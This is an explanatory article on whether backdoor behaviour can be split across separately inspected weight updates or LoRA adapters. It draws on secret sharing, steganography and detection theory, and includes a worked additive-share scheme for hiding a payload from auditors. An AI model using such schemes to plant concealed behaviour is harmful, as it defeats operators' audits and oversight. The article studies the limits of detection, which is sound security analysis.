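# Limits on detecting behaviour split across separately inspected weight updates

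## What is a weight update, and what does it mean to detect something in it?

A weight update is a set of numbers added to the weights of a trained AI model to change its behaviour. Developers exchange these updates as files, and a single model in use may combine several that different people made independently. Whoever runs the model may want to know whether an update introduces unwanted behaviour, and the obvious procedure is to inspect the updates one at a time. But the finished model's behaviour depends on all the updates together, so a behaviour might appear when they are combined even if no single update produces it. Cryptography and statistics both bear on whether this can happen. Cryptographers can divide a secret into pieces that are useless on their own, and statisticians have an exact measure of how well anyone can tell two sources of data apart.

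### Weights and updates

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. In a language model, the weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. If the sequence of operations is fixed, the weights determine how the model responds to any input, apart from any randomness its operator adds when picking words.

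A base model is a trained model, with known weights, that other people build on. They usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning produces a new list of weights of the same length, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the update. If three weights of the base model are 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and after fine-tuning they are 0.6, −1.2 and 1.7, the update is 0.1, 0 and −0.3. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined updates this way, called them "task vectors", and showed that one can do arithmetic with them. Adding an update to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it from the base model makes that model less likely to do what the fine-tuning taught.

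A full update is as large as the model. Most updates in circulation are much smaller, because their makers use a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W with n rows and m columns. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B with n rows and r columns and A with r rows and m columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W and serves as the update. The number r is the rank, and it is small. With n = m = 4 and r = 1, for instance:

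```
B (a column) = 1, 2, 0, −1        A (a row) = 0.3, 0, −0.1, 0.2

         0.3    0   −0.1    0.2
BA  =    0.6    0   −0.2    0.4
         0      0    0      0
        −0.3    0    0.1   −0.2
```

Eight stored numbers produce sixteen, but every row of the product must be a multiple of A. The reduction is much greater at realistic sizes. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-16 update to it needs about 131,000. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues replaced the 350-gigabyte file that stores a fine-tuned version with a 35-megabyte file, called an adapter, by using rank 4 and updating only two of the matrices in each layer.

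An auditor should inspect the product BA rather than the factors B and A, because different factors can give the same product. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A changes both factors but leaves BA the same. Once BA is added into W, the update is no longer stored separately. Anyone with the base model can subtract its weights from the finished weights to recover the total change, but if several updates were added, this gives only their sum.

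### Adding several updates

Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model and Δ₁, …, Δₖ for k updates. The composed model is the base model with all of them added:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λₖΔₖ

Each λ is a scaling factor, a number that sets how much its update counts. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the formula in this form. Absorbing each factor into its update shortens the formula to θ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₖ. The factors still matter in practice, because they are normally chosen by the person who combines the updates, who may not be the person who made or inspected them.

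Although the weights add exactly, the behaviours do not, because a network's output is a complicated function of its weights. How well a sum of updates works has to be tested by experiment. Ilharco and colleagues took updates for eight image-recognition tasks and found that a model with two of them added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialised models. With all eight added, the figure was 91.2%. Results with adapters from the public internet are less reliable. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four of them at full strength to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with about eight billion weights, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 70.7% to 60.3%. With the same four at half strength, the score was 70.5%.

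Some merging methods do not simply add the updates but, for example, discard small entries or resolve sign conflicts before averaging. The formula above does not describe these methods, so arguments about sums may not apply to them.

### Where updates from different sources meet

Public collections are the most visible place where adapters from different sources come together. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, put the number of LoRA adapters on the Hugging Face Hub, a large public repository for AI models, in the hundreds of thousands. They gathered 958 usable ones for a single base model and merged selections of them. In November 2026 Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, counted 8,530 adapter repositories for seven popular base models. The median rank was 16, and the median file for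 a base model of eight billion weights was 160 mebibytes. Nobody vouches for most of these adapters. Aharon and colleagues drew 80 public adapters at random and checked whether each declared the right base model and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount; 7.5% passed. Kliukovkin also examined 62 research systems for running many adapters on one base model, and none addressed which untrusted adapters to admit.

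How often people run several adapters at once is less clear. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, analysed 68,195 processing records from Alibaba's commercial image generator. Of these, 22.3% used at least one adapter and 1.6% used two or more. The maximum was six, and each adapter had its own scaling factor. Kliukovkin found no public record of language model requests that identifies the adapters used, so the corresponding figure for language models is unknown.

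Model merging combines several fine-tuned models into one. If they share a base model, averaging k of them is the same as adding each model's update to the base, scaled by 1/k. The shared base is also the main reason merging works. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in the same region of good solutions, so points between them are good too. Song and Zheng describe merging as a mainstream part of language-model development, with toolkits such as MergeKit. Companies also use it internally. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a business-oriented language model, describes how several teams improved different capabilities separately and then merged their contributions.

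In the third setting, the updates come from strangers while the base model is still in training. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 72 billion weights over the internet with unvetted participants. In each round, a participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps and uploaded a compressed version of the change in its weights. A validator chose which updates to include, mainly by measuring the model's prediction error on a small batch of text before and after applying a single participant's update. This was a single-update audit, though its purpose was to reward useful work. The system then averaged the selected updates and applied the average to the shared model, which became the base model for the next round. *Agora* (2026) reports a comparable open run, in which 330 contributing machines trained a model of 8.6 billion weights over 40 days.

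### Behaviour scores, backdoors and triggers

Detecting a behaviour requires a way to measure it, such as a behaviour score, which is a number for how strongly a model shows the behaviour. To study offensive language, Ilharco and colleagues generated a thousand texts with GPT-2 Large, an early language model, and used the percentage that a classifier labelled toxic as the score. The base model scored 4.8%. Fine-tuning on hostile internet comments raised the score to 57%, and subtracting the resulting weight update from the base model lowered it to 0.8%. A random update of the same size left it at 4.8%, so the effect depended on the update's content, not just its size.

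Any such score depends on the inputs used to measure it. This is a problem when the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only on special inputs called triggers. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known demonstration in which a traffic-sign detector read stop signs correctly until someone added a particular sticker, the trigger, which made it read them as speed-limit signs. A score computed on ordinary road photographs would not have revealed the backdoor. The error rate on signs with the sticker would have, but an inspector who doesn't know about the sticker has no reason to measure it.

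### Who is inspecting

What an inspection can achieve depends first on whether the inspector can read the numbers in the update or can only send inputs to the base model with the update added and look at the answers. Reading the numbers is sometimes enough to identify a faulty update. Aharon and colleagues computed the norm of each adapter, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries and measures its overall size. A supposed programming adapter had a norm of 0.02, while four sound adapters had norms between 1.07 and 16.62, so it could hardly change anything. Another adapter, made for the wrong version of the base model, had a norm of about 46. It passed the size check but produced meaningless changes in behaviour, and the mismatch in its declared base model revealed the problem. They warn that an adapter can pass both checks and still carry a backdoor.

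Someone who has the numbers and the base model can also run the two together. So if computing time is no obstacle, reading access is never worse than access to answers alone.

An unlimited inspector can carry out any calculation, however long, while a feasible inspector has to finish in a realistic time on realistic machines. Suppose a trigger is a sequence of 20 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10⁹⁴ such sequences. The unlimited inspector can find the trigger by trying them all, but the feasible inspector has to hope for a shortcut, perhaps some trace of the trigger in the weights. Proofs that hold against unlimited inspectors are stronger but tend to need stricter conditions.

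### Detection as a guess between two distributions

Honest developers can produce different updates even from identical data, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of A. An inspector therefore has to compare a suspicious update with a probability distribution rather than a single honest update. This reference distribution, P, describes how likely honest developers are to produce each possible update. A source with something to conceal draws its updates from another distribution, Q.

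Detection is then a guessing game. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw an update from P or Q, and the inspector has to say which distribution the update came from. Pichler and colleagues formulate backdoor detection this way. A test is a rule that assigns either "P" or "Q" to each possible update, and its quality is the probability that the answer is right.

The best achievable quality depends on a single number. An event is any set of possible outcomes, and the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV for short, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. Now take any test, and let E be the set on which it answers "Q". If the update came from P, the test is right with probability 1 − P(E). If it came from Q, the test is right with probability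 Q(E). At even odds the overall probability of being right is

½(1 − P(E)) + ½Q(E) = ½ + ½(Q(E) − P(E)).

The difference in the last bracket is at most TV, by definition. It equals TV if E consists of the outcomes that are more likely under Q than under P. The best test is therefore right with probability (1 + TV)/2. *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2026) contains essentially this proof, and *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025) states the formula for guessing games in cryptography.

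A coin makes a good example. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The event "heads" has probability 0.5 under one and 0.6 under the other, "tails" differs by the same amount, and no other event differs at all. So TV = 0.1, and a single toss allows at most (1 + 0.1)/2 = 55%. Only four rules exist, which makes it easy to check:

| Rule after one toss | Right if the coin is fair | Right if it is 60/40 | Average |
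|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "fair" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answer "60/40" on heads, "fair" on tails | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Answer "60/40" on tails, "fair" on heads | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Always answer "60/40" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

More tosses make the answer more reliable. After a hundred, the best rule is to answer "60/40" if there are at least 56 heads, which is right about 84% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a weight update, which contains a great many numbers. If each deviates a little from what honest training would produce, and the deviations are more or less independent, the evidence adds up as it does over many tosses, and the inspector may end up nearly certain.

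The assumption of even odds is artificial, since most updates are presumably honest. If one in a thousand is bad, a test that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches no bad updates. TV also gives a limit that does not depend on the odds. The share of bad updates a test catches, minus the share of honest updates it wrongly flags, is at most TV. At TV = 0.1, a test that flags 1% of honest updates catches at most 11% of the bad ones.

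The formula assumes that the inspector knows both P and Q and can compute without limit, but real auditors know less. Pichler and colleagues rank detectors by what they receive, from the trained model and some clean data up to full knowledge of both distributions. They prove that if the training data can take infinitely many values, then for any detector that knows only the clean distribution, there is some backdoor that it detects no better than guessing. Learning the distributions from examples can also be impractical. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites the known result that checking whether strings of n bits are uniformly random, in the sense of TV, takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, which is about a million billion for 100 bits.

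Bun and colleagues study a smaller distance, which takes the maximum over a chosen class of tests instead of over all events. With the class of all tests, it equals TV. With the class of tests that run in feasible time, it measures what a feasible inspector can achieve, and it can be close to 0 while TV is close to 1. For example, an inspector with unlimited computing time can tell encrypted messages from random noise by trying every key, but as far as anyone knows, a feasible inspector cannot. If an inspector sees only answers, P and Q become distributions of answers and the same formula applies.

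### The question

A base model has publicly known weights, and k updates from different sources are added to it. The composed model shows a behaviour that the base model lacks. An inspector may examine any strict subset of the updates, which leaves out at least one, and must distinguish it from updates that honest developers would have supplied. The first question is whether the sources can choose their updates so that no test on any strict subset does better than random guessing. If they can't, the next question is whether they can limit every test to doing only slightly better, or ensure that any better test would need an unrealistic amount of computing.

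## What would it mean for every incomplete set of updates to reveal nothing?

An update can reveal nothing in two senses. The inspector may be unable to work out what it conceals, which cryptographers call secrecy, or the update may look innocent, so that the inspector cannot tell it conceals anything. The second sense should matter more to an auditor, because an operator who finds an update suspicious can refuse it without learning what it conceals.

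### Secrecy and innocent appearance

Claude Shannon drew this distinction in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the founding paper of the mathematical theory of ciphers. He separated concealment systems, such as invisible ink, from "true" secrecy systems, in which the enemy can see that there is a message but not what it means. He analysed only true secrecy systems and set concealment aside as "primarily a psychological problem".

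Secret sharing can completely hide the payload, which is the total weight change that produces the hidden behaviour, without making the individual updates look innocent. In its simplest form, a dealer splits a number into pieces, called shares, that look random one by one and add up to the secret. But a weight update filled with random-looking numbers does not look ordinary. Suppose honest developers supply rank-16 adapters for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. A matrix of that size filled with independent random decimals almost certainly has rank 4,096, so an inspector can separate the two kinds without error by computing the rank, while learning nothing about the payload. Ahmad and Rass (2023), in *How to Plausibly Deny Steganographic Secrets*, likewise observe that conventional secret sharing keeps the secret confidential but not the shares. They propose a variant whose users can plausibly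 deny that some shares exist.

Visual cryptography divides a picture among transparencies, and stacking them makes the picture visible. *Extended capabilities for visual cryptography* describes a version in which each transparency also shows an unrelated, recognisable picture, while any set of transparencies not meant to reveal the hidden picture still gives no information about it. But a transparency that shows a recognisable picture can still look different from an ordinary transparency. Similarly, an update that improves a model's French might still contain values that no honest training run would produce.

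Steganography is the study of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material. In its standard example, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. The warden stops all correspondence at the first suspicion, so they can't use a cipher and their letters must pass for normal ones. *Defining Security in Steganographic Systems* (Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas) points out that some early definitions of security missed this requirement. They required that the warden learn nothing about the hidden message, which presupposes that there is one.

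### Cachin's model

Christian Cachin gave a definition in 1998 that avoids this mistake. It compares the distribution of ordinary letters, or covers, with the distribution of letters that carry a message. In the notation used for updates so far, P is the honest distribution and Q the other one. Cachin measured the gap between them by the relative entropy,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible objects x. A system is ε-secure if D(P‖Q) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is 0, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. No part of the definition mentions the message or its meaning.

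Relative entropy, D, also limits what a warden can achieve, because the total variation distance (TV) is never more than √(D/2). For the fair coin and the 60/40 coin, D is ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. This bounds TV at 0.101, close to its true value of 0.1. The bound can also be very loose. If one honest update in a million consists entirely of zeros, and a tampering source copies the honest distribution except that it never produces that update, the relative entropy is infinite while TV is one in a million. TV is the more convenient measure here because it translates directly into the inspector's chance of being right.

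Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas object that nobody knows the distribution of normal covers in practice. The error in a warden's approximation may be larger than the changes made by the hidden message, which would make the approximation useless for detecting it. The objection applies at least as strongly to weight updates. No one has written down the distribution of honest adapters for a given base model, and developers' habits change. Pichler and colleagues note that almost all published backdoor defences report results only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate on clean ones, so even rough measurements on clean models are scarce.

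Lacking a formula for the distribution of honest updates is only a limited obstacle to someone trying to hide behaviour in weight updates. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford prove in *Provably Secure Steganography* that secure hiding requires the ability to sample from the channel of ordinary messages, which is possible without a formula for that channel. Anyone who can fine-tune a model honestly can sample honest updates.

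### The definition

Let P now be the joint distribution of k honest updates, and Q the joint distribution of k tampered ones. A joint distribution records how the updates depend on one another as well as how each varies. For a strict subset S of the updates, write Pₛ and Qₛ for the distributions of the updates in S alone. Then:

- Hiding is perfect if Pₛ = Qₛ for every strict subset S.
- Hiding is statistical, with error ε, if TV(Pₛ, Qₛ) ≤ ε for every strict subset S.

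Under statistical hiding, an inspector who receives any incomplete set of updates and guesses between two equally likely possibilities is right with probability at most (1 + ε)/2. It is enough to check the subsets that leave out exactly one update, because ignoring more updates can never make the two possibilities easier to tell apart. Six updates have 63 strict subsets, counting the empty one, but only six of them need to be checked.

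The definition also requires the composed model to show the behaviour with high probability if the updates come from Q, and with low probability if they come from P. Without this second condition, Q = P would satisfy the definition even though nothing would be hidden.

Cryptographers know that two distributions can agree on every strict subset of their variables and still differ as a whole. *Bounded Indistinguishability and the Complexity of Recovering Secrets* (Bogdanov, Ishai and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. One distribution is uniform over the three-bit strings with an even number of ones (000, 011, 101 and 110), and the other is uniform over those with an odd number (001, 010, 100 and 111). Any two of the bits take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often in both distributions, so seeing two bits gives no information about which distribution they came from, while seeing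 all three identifies it.

The pieces look random in this example, but the definition requires only that they have the same distribution under P and Q. Bogdanov and colleagues also consider writing each string twice, so that 011 becomes 011011. The first and fourth bits are then always equal, so the strings are obviously not random, but any two bits still have the same distribution in the even and odd cases.

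Bogdanov and colleagues treat a pair of such distributions as a way of sharing a single bit, with shares of 0 drawn from one distribution and shares of 1 from the other. For weight updates, the bit is whether anything has been tampered with, so keeping it secret means making tampered updates look innocent. In secret sharing, a dealer designs both distributions and the procedure for recovering the secret. Here, honest developers fix P, and the recovery procedure is fixed as adding the updates to the base model and running it. The existence of secret sharing therefore does not establish that a suitable Q exists under these restrictions.

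### When the inspector's computing time is limited

The computational version considers only tests that run in realistic time. For every strict subset of the updates, any such test must have only a negligible advantage over guessing. Negligible means that as some size parameter grows, such as the length of a key, the advantage eventually falls below one over any fixed power of that parameter. Perfect hiding implies statistical hiding for every ε, and statistical hiding implies computational hiding if ε is negligible.

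*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest precedent for whole models. Its definition names an honest training algorithm and requires that no feasible test can distinguish that algorithm's output from the backdoored model. The test can only query the model in the black-box form of the definition, but receives the model's complete description, including its weights, in the white-box form. The choice of honest algorithm matters because a model that passes for the product of one training procedure might stand out as the product of another. For updates, the reference distribution takes the place of the honest algorithm, so an auditor told that a hidden change is undetectable needs to know which honest developers it was compared with.

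A computational definition also makes the unknown distribution less of a problem, because nobody has to write the distribution down. Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas set up their definition as a game. The warden may first collect as many ordinary covers as time allows and obtain objects that carry messages of the warden's choosing. The warden then tries, as before, to tell a plain cover from one with a message. An inspector of updates could do the same by training honest updates and studying known tampered ones.

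### Inspecting one at a time

Hiding behaviour from an inspector who sees one update at a time is a weaker property than hiding it from one who can see any strict subset of the updates. In a variant of the example, the first two bits are equal in one case and different in the other, and the third is an independent coin toss. Each bit alone is a fair coin toss in both cases, but the first two together reveal which case holds. The two properties are equivalent when k = 2, because the only non-empty strict subsets are single updates. With more updates, auditing pairs or triples can detect behaviour that auditing single updates misses.

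How much larger subsets can add depends on the size of the pieces and whether they are interchangeable. Williamson (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Symmetric Approximate Bounded Indistinguishability*, studies one-bit pieces whose distributions stay the same when the pieces are reordered. The approximate version of the property lets subsets up to a given size differ by a small total variation distance (TV), as in statistical hiding. In this setting, hiding a difference from medium-sized subsets also nearly hides it from larger ones. If subsets of 500 out of 1,000 bits show no difference, Williamson's bound implies that subsets of 900 differ by a TV of at most about 0.004. Weight updates satisfy neither condition, because each contains thousands or millions of numbers and an update for mathematics is not interchangeable with one for French. With larger pieces, the change can be abrupt. In a threshold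 secret-sharing scheme, a set one share short of the threshold reveals nothing about the secret, and adding one more share reveals all of it.

If hiding is perfect, rejecting a combination whenever any of its updates fails a single-update test gains almost nothing. Suppose the test wrongly flags 1% of honest updates. It then flags each tampered update with the same 1% probability, so it flags at least one of six with probability at most 6%, however the six depend on one another. Six independent honest updates trigger the same alarm 5.9% of the time. This limit doesn't apply if the inspector keeps all six files and compares them, because the definition covers only incomplete sets.

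### Why no update can be cleared for every combination

Operators would like a certificate that an update is safe whatever they add it to. No update can earn one. Take any first update Δ₁ and any target weights θ*, however undesirable the resulting model. The second update

Δ₂ = θ* − θ₀ − Δ₁

gives θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ = θ*. With the three-weight base model from before (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), the honest update (0.1, 0, −0.3) and the target (0.9, 0.4, 1.0), the completing update is (0.3, 1.6, −0.7). Scaling factors make no difference as long as they are known and the second one isn't zero. The argument works for an update from the most careful laboratory, and even for an update that consists of zeros and changes nothing.

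Inspection can still be useful, because the argument shows only that a completing update exists, not that it looks harmless. If Δ₁ is a benign adapter, the completing update has to contain the entire payload and reverse Δ₁, so it may well stand out in size, in rank or in its effect on the base model by itself. The argument does rule out an unconditional guarantee about Δ₁. A meaningful certificate has to restrict which updates Δ₁ can be combined with, for instance to those on a fixed list, below a stated size or drawn from the reference distribution.

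Limiting rank is a natural restriction because most adapters already have a rank limit. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. If every update has rank at most r, then Δ₁ with k − 1 companions can reach only those targets for which θ* − θ₀ − Δ₁ has rank at most (k − 1)r in every matrix, which excludes nearly all targets. An n-by-m matrix of rank r has r(n + m − r) degrees of freedom, or independently chosen numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a single rank-16 companion has 130,816 degrees of freedom, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in an unrestricted update. Five companions raise this to 3.9%, and reaching every possible target takes 256.

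These percentages count weights, not behaviours, which is a serious weakness for an auditor. Low-rank adapters became popular because a small rank is enough to teach a model a great deal. The companion update only has to produce the behaviour, so it doesn't need to reverse Δ₁ or reach an exact target. With a rank limit, the literal completing-update argument fails for most θ*, but this doesn't show that any particular behaviour is out of reach.

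### Why the complete set cannot hide

An inspector who sees every update is in a much stronger position. Say that the composed model shows the behaviour when its behaviour score exceeds some fixed threshold, and let E be the event that this happens. Suppose that honest combinations show the behaviour with probability at most β, and tampered ones with probability at least 1 − α. The weights of the base model are public, so the k updates determine the composed model, and with it whether E occurs. E is one of the events over which TV takes its maximum, hence

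TV(P, Q) ≥ Q(E) − P(E) ≥ (1 − α) − β = 1 − α − β.

If tampering succeeds 95% of the time and honest combinations show the behaviour 1% of the time, TV is at least 0.94, and the best test is right at least 97% of the time. An inspector can reach 97% by adding up the updates and checking whether the model shows the behaviour. An inspector with limited computing power may be unable to run this test because there are too many inputs to try. The inspector must also know which behaviour to look for, or know both distributions. If the inspector has that knowledge and unlimited computing power, no choice of updates can avoid this bound.

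The bound depends on β being small, meaning that honest models lack the behaviour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a certain class of networks, tampered and honest models can be close in total variation even when the inspector sees all the weights. This is consistent with the bound because the weakness is a pair of quite different inputs that produce almost the same output, and honest networks of this class also contain such pairs. β is therefore close to 1, and 1 − α − β is about 0 or below. The tamperer's advantage is knowing one of these pairs, which no feasible search can find under standard cryptographic assumptions. Inspecting the weights cannot reveal this knowledge because it is not a property of the weights.

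If honest models lack a behaviour, a single update that produces it alone cannot be hidden in the information-theoretic sense. When the behaviour is split across k updates, an inspector with only k − 1 of them cannot compute the composed model and so cannot determine whether E occurs, which means the inequality does not apply. It still applies to the partial models that the inspector can build. If hiding is perfect, the base model with any strict subset of the updates added shows the behaviour exactly as often as it would with honest updates, so the excess can appear only when the last update is added.

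The tampering sources also have to coordinate. Suppose they choose their updates independently, and honest developers also train independently. The TV between the two joint distributions is then at most the sum of the TVs for the single updates, an inequality that Pichler and colleagues use for independent training examples. Under statistical hiding, this gives 1 − α − β ≤ kε. With six updates and the figures above, ε must be at least 0.94/6, or about 0.16, so at least one update differs that much from honest ones on its own. Perfect hiding is impossible here because it would require the sum to be zero, and the sum must be at least 0.94. To hide better than this bound allows, the sources must make their updates depend on one another, through shared random numbers, a common plan or access to each other's files.

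## Can updates hide a behaviour perfectly when addition wraps around?

The sources need updates whose dependence on one another can't be detected from any incomplete set. Secret sharing, which divides a number into pieces, produces such updates if sums wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock.

### Threshold schemes

Adi Shamir and G. R. Blakley published the first secret-sharing methods in 1979. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Padlocks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's arithmetic method gives each scientist a single number.

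To let any two people recover a secret number, one can choose a random straight line whose height at x = 0 is the secret and give each person a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line, while a single point is compatible with every possible secret. For a threshold of t people, Shamir replaced the line with a random polynomial of degree t − 1, which t points determine. He worked modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. For any t − 1 points and any candidate secret, exactly one polynomial then fits, and all these polynomials are equally likely, so t − 1 people learn nothing about the secret. In Blakley's geometric method, as described in *On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983), each piece specifies a hyperplane, the counterpart of a plane in higher dimensions, and the secret is the point where the hyperplanes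 meet.

With shares at x = 1 and x = 2, Shamir's scheme recovers the secret by doubling the first height and subtracting the second. Someone composing a model just adds the updates, so the relevant scheme is one where plain addition recovers the secret and every share is necessary.

### The additive scheme

Arithmetic modulo 256 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 255, and subtracts 256 from any larger sum until it falls in that range. To share the secret 37 between two people, a dealer picks the first share at random, say 200. The second share must be 37 − 200 = −163, which becomes 93 after adding 256. Adding the shares gives 200 + 93 = 293, and 293 − 256 = 37.

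Either share alone fits every secret equally well:

| Possible secret | Partner that 200 would need | Partner that 93 would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 163 |
| 1 | 57 | 164 |
| 37 | 93 | 200 |
| 255 | 55 | 162 |

The other 252 rows follow the same pattern, with exactly one partner for each secret. The dealer drew the first share without regard to the secret, so the probability of drawing 200 was 1/256 for every secret. The second share is 93 only if the first was the partner in the last column, which also has a probability of 1/256 for every secret.

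The proof extends to k shares and any modulus q. The dealer draws the first k − 1 shares independently and uniformly from the integers 0 to q − 1, and sets the last to the secret minus their sum. If the last share is missing, the others are independent and uniformly random by construction. If an earlier share is missing, the values of the other k − 1 determine it, because the total must equal the secret. Exactly one of the dealer's q^(k−1) equally likely choices therefore produces any given combination of k − 1 values, so each combination has probability 1/q^(k−1), whatever the secret. The argument uses only addition and subtraction, so q need not be prime.

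### Sharing a whole update

The same scheme covers a list of weights if the dealer treats each one separately and uses fresh random numbers every time. Imagine a base model with weights from 0 to 255 and updates that add modulo 256. A decrease of 6 is then an increase of 250, because both lead to the same remainder. With three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 20 | 30 |
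| First update | 200 | 14 | 91 |
| Second update | 93 | 242 | 159 |
| Sum of the updates (payload) | 37 | 0 | 250 |
| Composed model | 47 | 20 | 24 |

For d weights and k updates, any k − 1 of the updates are equally likely to take any of 256^(d(k−1)) values, regardless of the payload. Inspecting them therefore reveals nothing about the payload, however long the inspector computes. Running the model with an incomplete set of updates doesn't help either, because the inspector is then testing a random network. Adding uniformly random numbers to the base weights modulo 256 gives uniformly random weights.

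In principle, this meets the definition of perfect hiding if honest updates have the same form. Let P consist of shares of a harmless total change, such as one that improves the model's French, and let Q consist of shares of the payload. Any strict subset of the shares is uniformly random under both P and Q, so the total variation distance between its two distributions is zero. The composed models still differ as much as the two totals do.

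Whether this works depends on the choice of P, however. If honest developers supply ordinary fine-tuning updates, uniform noise stands out immediately and innocent appearance fails. If they each supply independent noise, their composed model is random, so P isn't a usable reference distribution either. The honest updates have to contain random numbers that cancel when all the updates are added, which requires the developers to coordinate.

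The operator must also add the updates at full strength. At half strength, the shares 200 and 93 become 100 and 46.5, which total 146.5 instead of 18.5. People who merge adapters normally choose scaling factors after receiving the files. An operator who does this would probably break the composed model rather than activate the payload.

### What perfect secrecy costs

Karnin and colleagues proved that in every scheme where k shares determine the secret and k − 1 give no information about it, each share must have at least as much entropy as the secret. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For example, a number equally likely to be any of 256 values has 8 bits. Since k − 1 shares leave the secret completely uncertain, the last share must remove all of that uncertainty, and it cannot supply more information than its own entropy.

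For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and 8-bit entries, each share in the additive scheme uses about 134 million random bits, or 17 megabytes, which no compression can shrink. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix stores 128 times fewer numbers, so it is too small to hold such a share. Splitting each of the adapter's two thin factors into shares also fails, because the products of the pieces don't add up to the original product. For example, if the factors 3 and 5 are split into 1 + 2 and 4 + 1, the two adapters contribute 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 instead of 15.

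The theorem's bound, though, depends on how uncertain the inspector is about the payload, not on its file size. If the inspector knows that the payload is one of two equally likely candidates, its entropy is one bit, and the theorem requires only one bit of entropy from each share. The additive scheme produces so much noise because it hides every possible payload at once. The entropy bound alone therefore doesn't prove that every perfectly hiding set of updates must look like noise.

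### Masked updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the honest participants do coordinate their random numbers. Participants train a shared model on data that stays on their own devices, and a server combines the updates they send. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) uses phone keyboards as its motivating example. A server that reads someone's latest update can sometimes recover individual words they typed. The server needs only the total of all updates to improve the model, so secure aggregation gives it only that total.

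Every pair of participants agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat have the updates 5, 12 and 20. Ann and Ben agree on the mask 100, Ann and Cat on 200, and Ben and Cat on 50:

| Participant | Update | Masks | Message, modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | + 100 + 200 | 49 |
| Ben | 12 | − 100 + 50 | 218 |
| Cat | 20 | − 200 − 50 | 26 |
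| Total | 37 | 0 | 293 − 256 = 37 |

The three messages are additive shares of 37, although no dealer made them. Bonawitz and colleagues show that such messages are uniformly random except that they must have the right sum. The updates 37, 0 and 0 would have been as likely to produce 49, 218 and 26 as the actual updates were, so even a server with all three messages can determine only the total. The modulus must be large enough that the true total never wraps. With three participants and updates from 0 to 85, the largest total is 255, so a modulus of 256 is just large enough.

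The scheme has two practical problems. First, exchanging masks as long as the model requires sending a lot of data, so each pair agrees on a short seed and expands it with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no feasible test can tell from true randomness. This weakens the hiding from perfect to computational. Second, participants sometimes lose their connection. If Cat disappears before sending anything, the server computes 49 + 218 = 267, or 11, instead of 5 + 12 = 17, because the masks shared with Cat remain in the total. Participants therefore distribute Shamir shares of their secret keys in advance, so that enough survivors can reconstruct the missing masks. But if Cat's message is only late, the server could then remove its masks and read the update. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, private mask to their message, and the survivors help remove either that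 participant's pairwise masks or the private one, but not both.

In the prototype, with 500 participants and updates of 100,000 entries, each participant spent about 0.85 seconds computing. The server needed 2 seconds if everyone stayed and 62 seconds if a tenth of the participants dropped out. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that industry has consistently used single-server designs like this one because a second independent server is costly to arrange.

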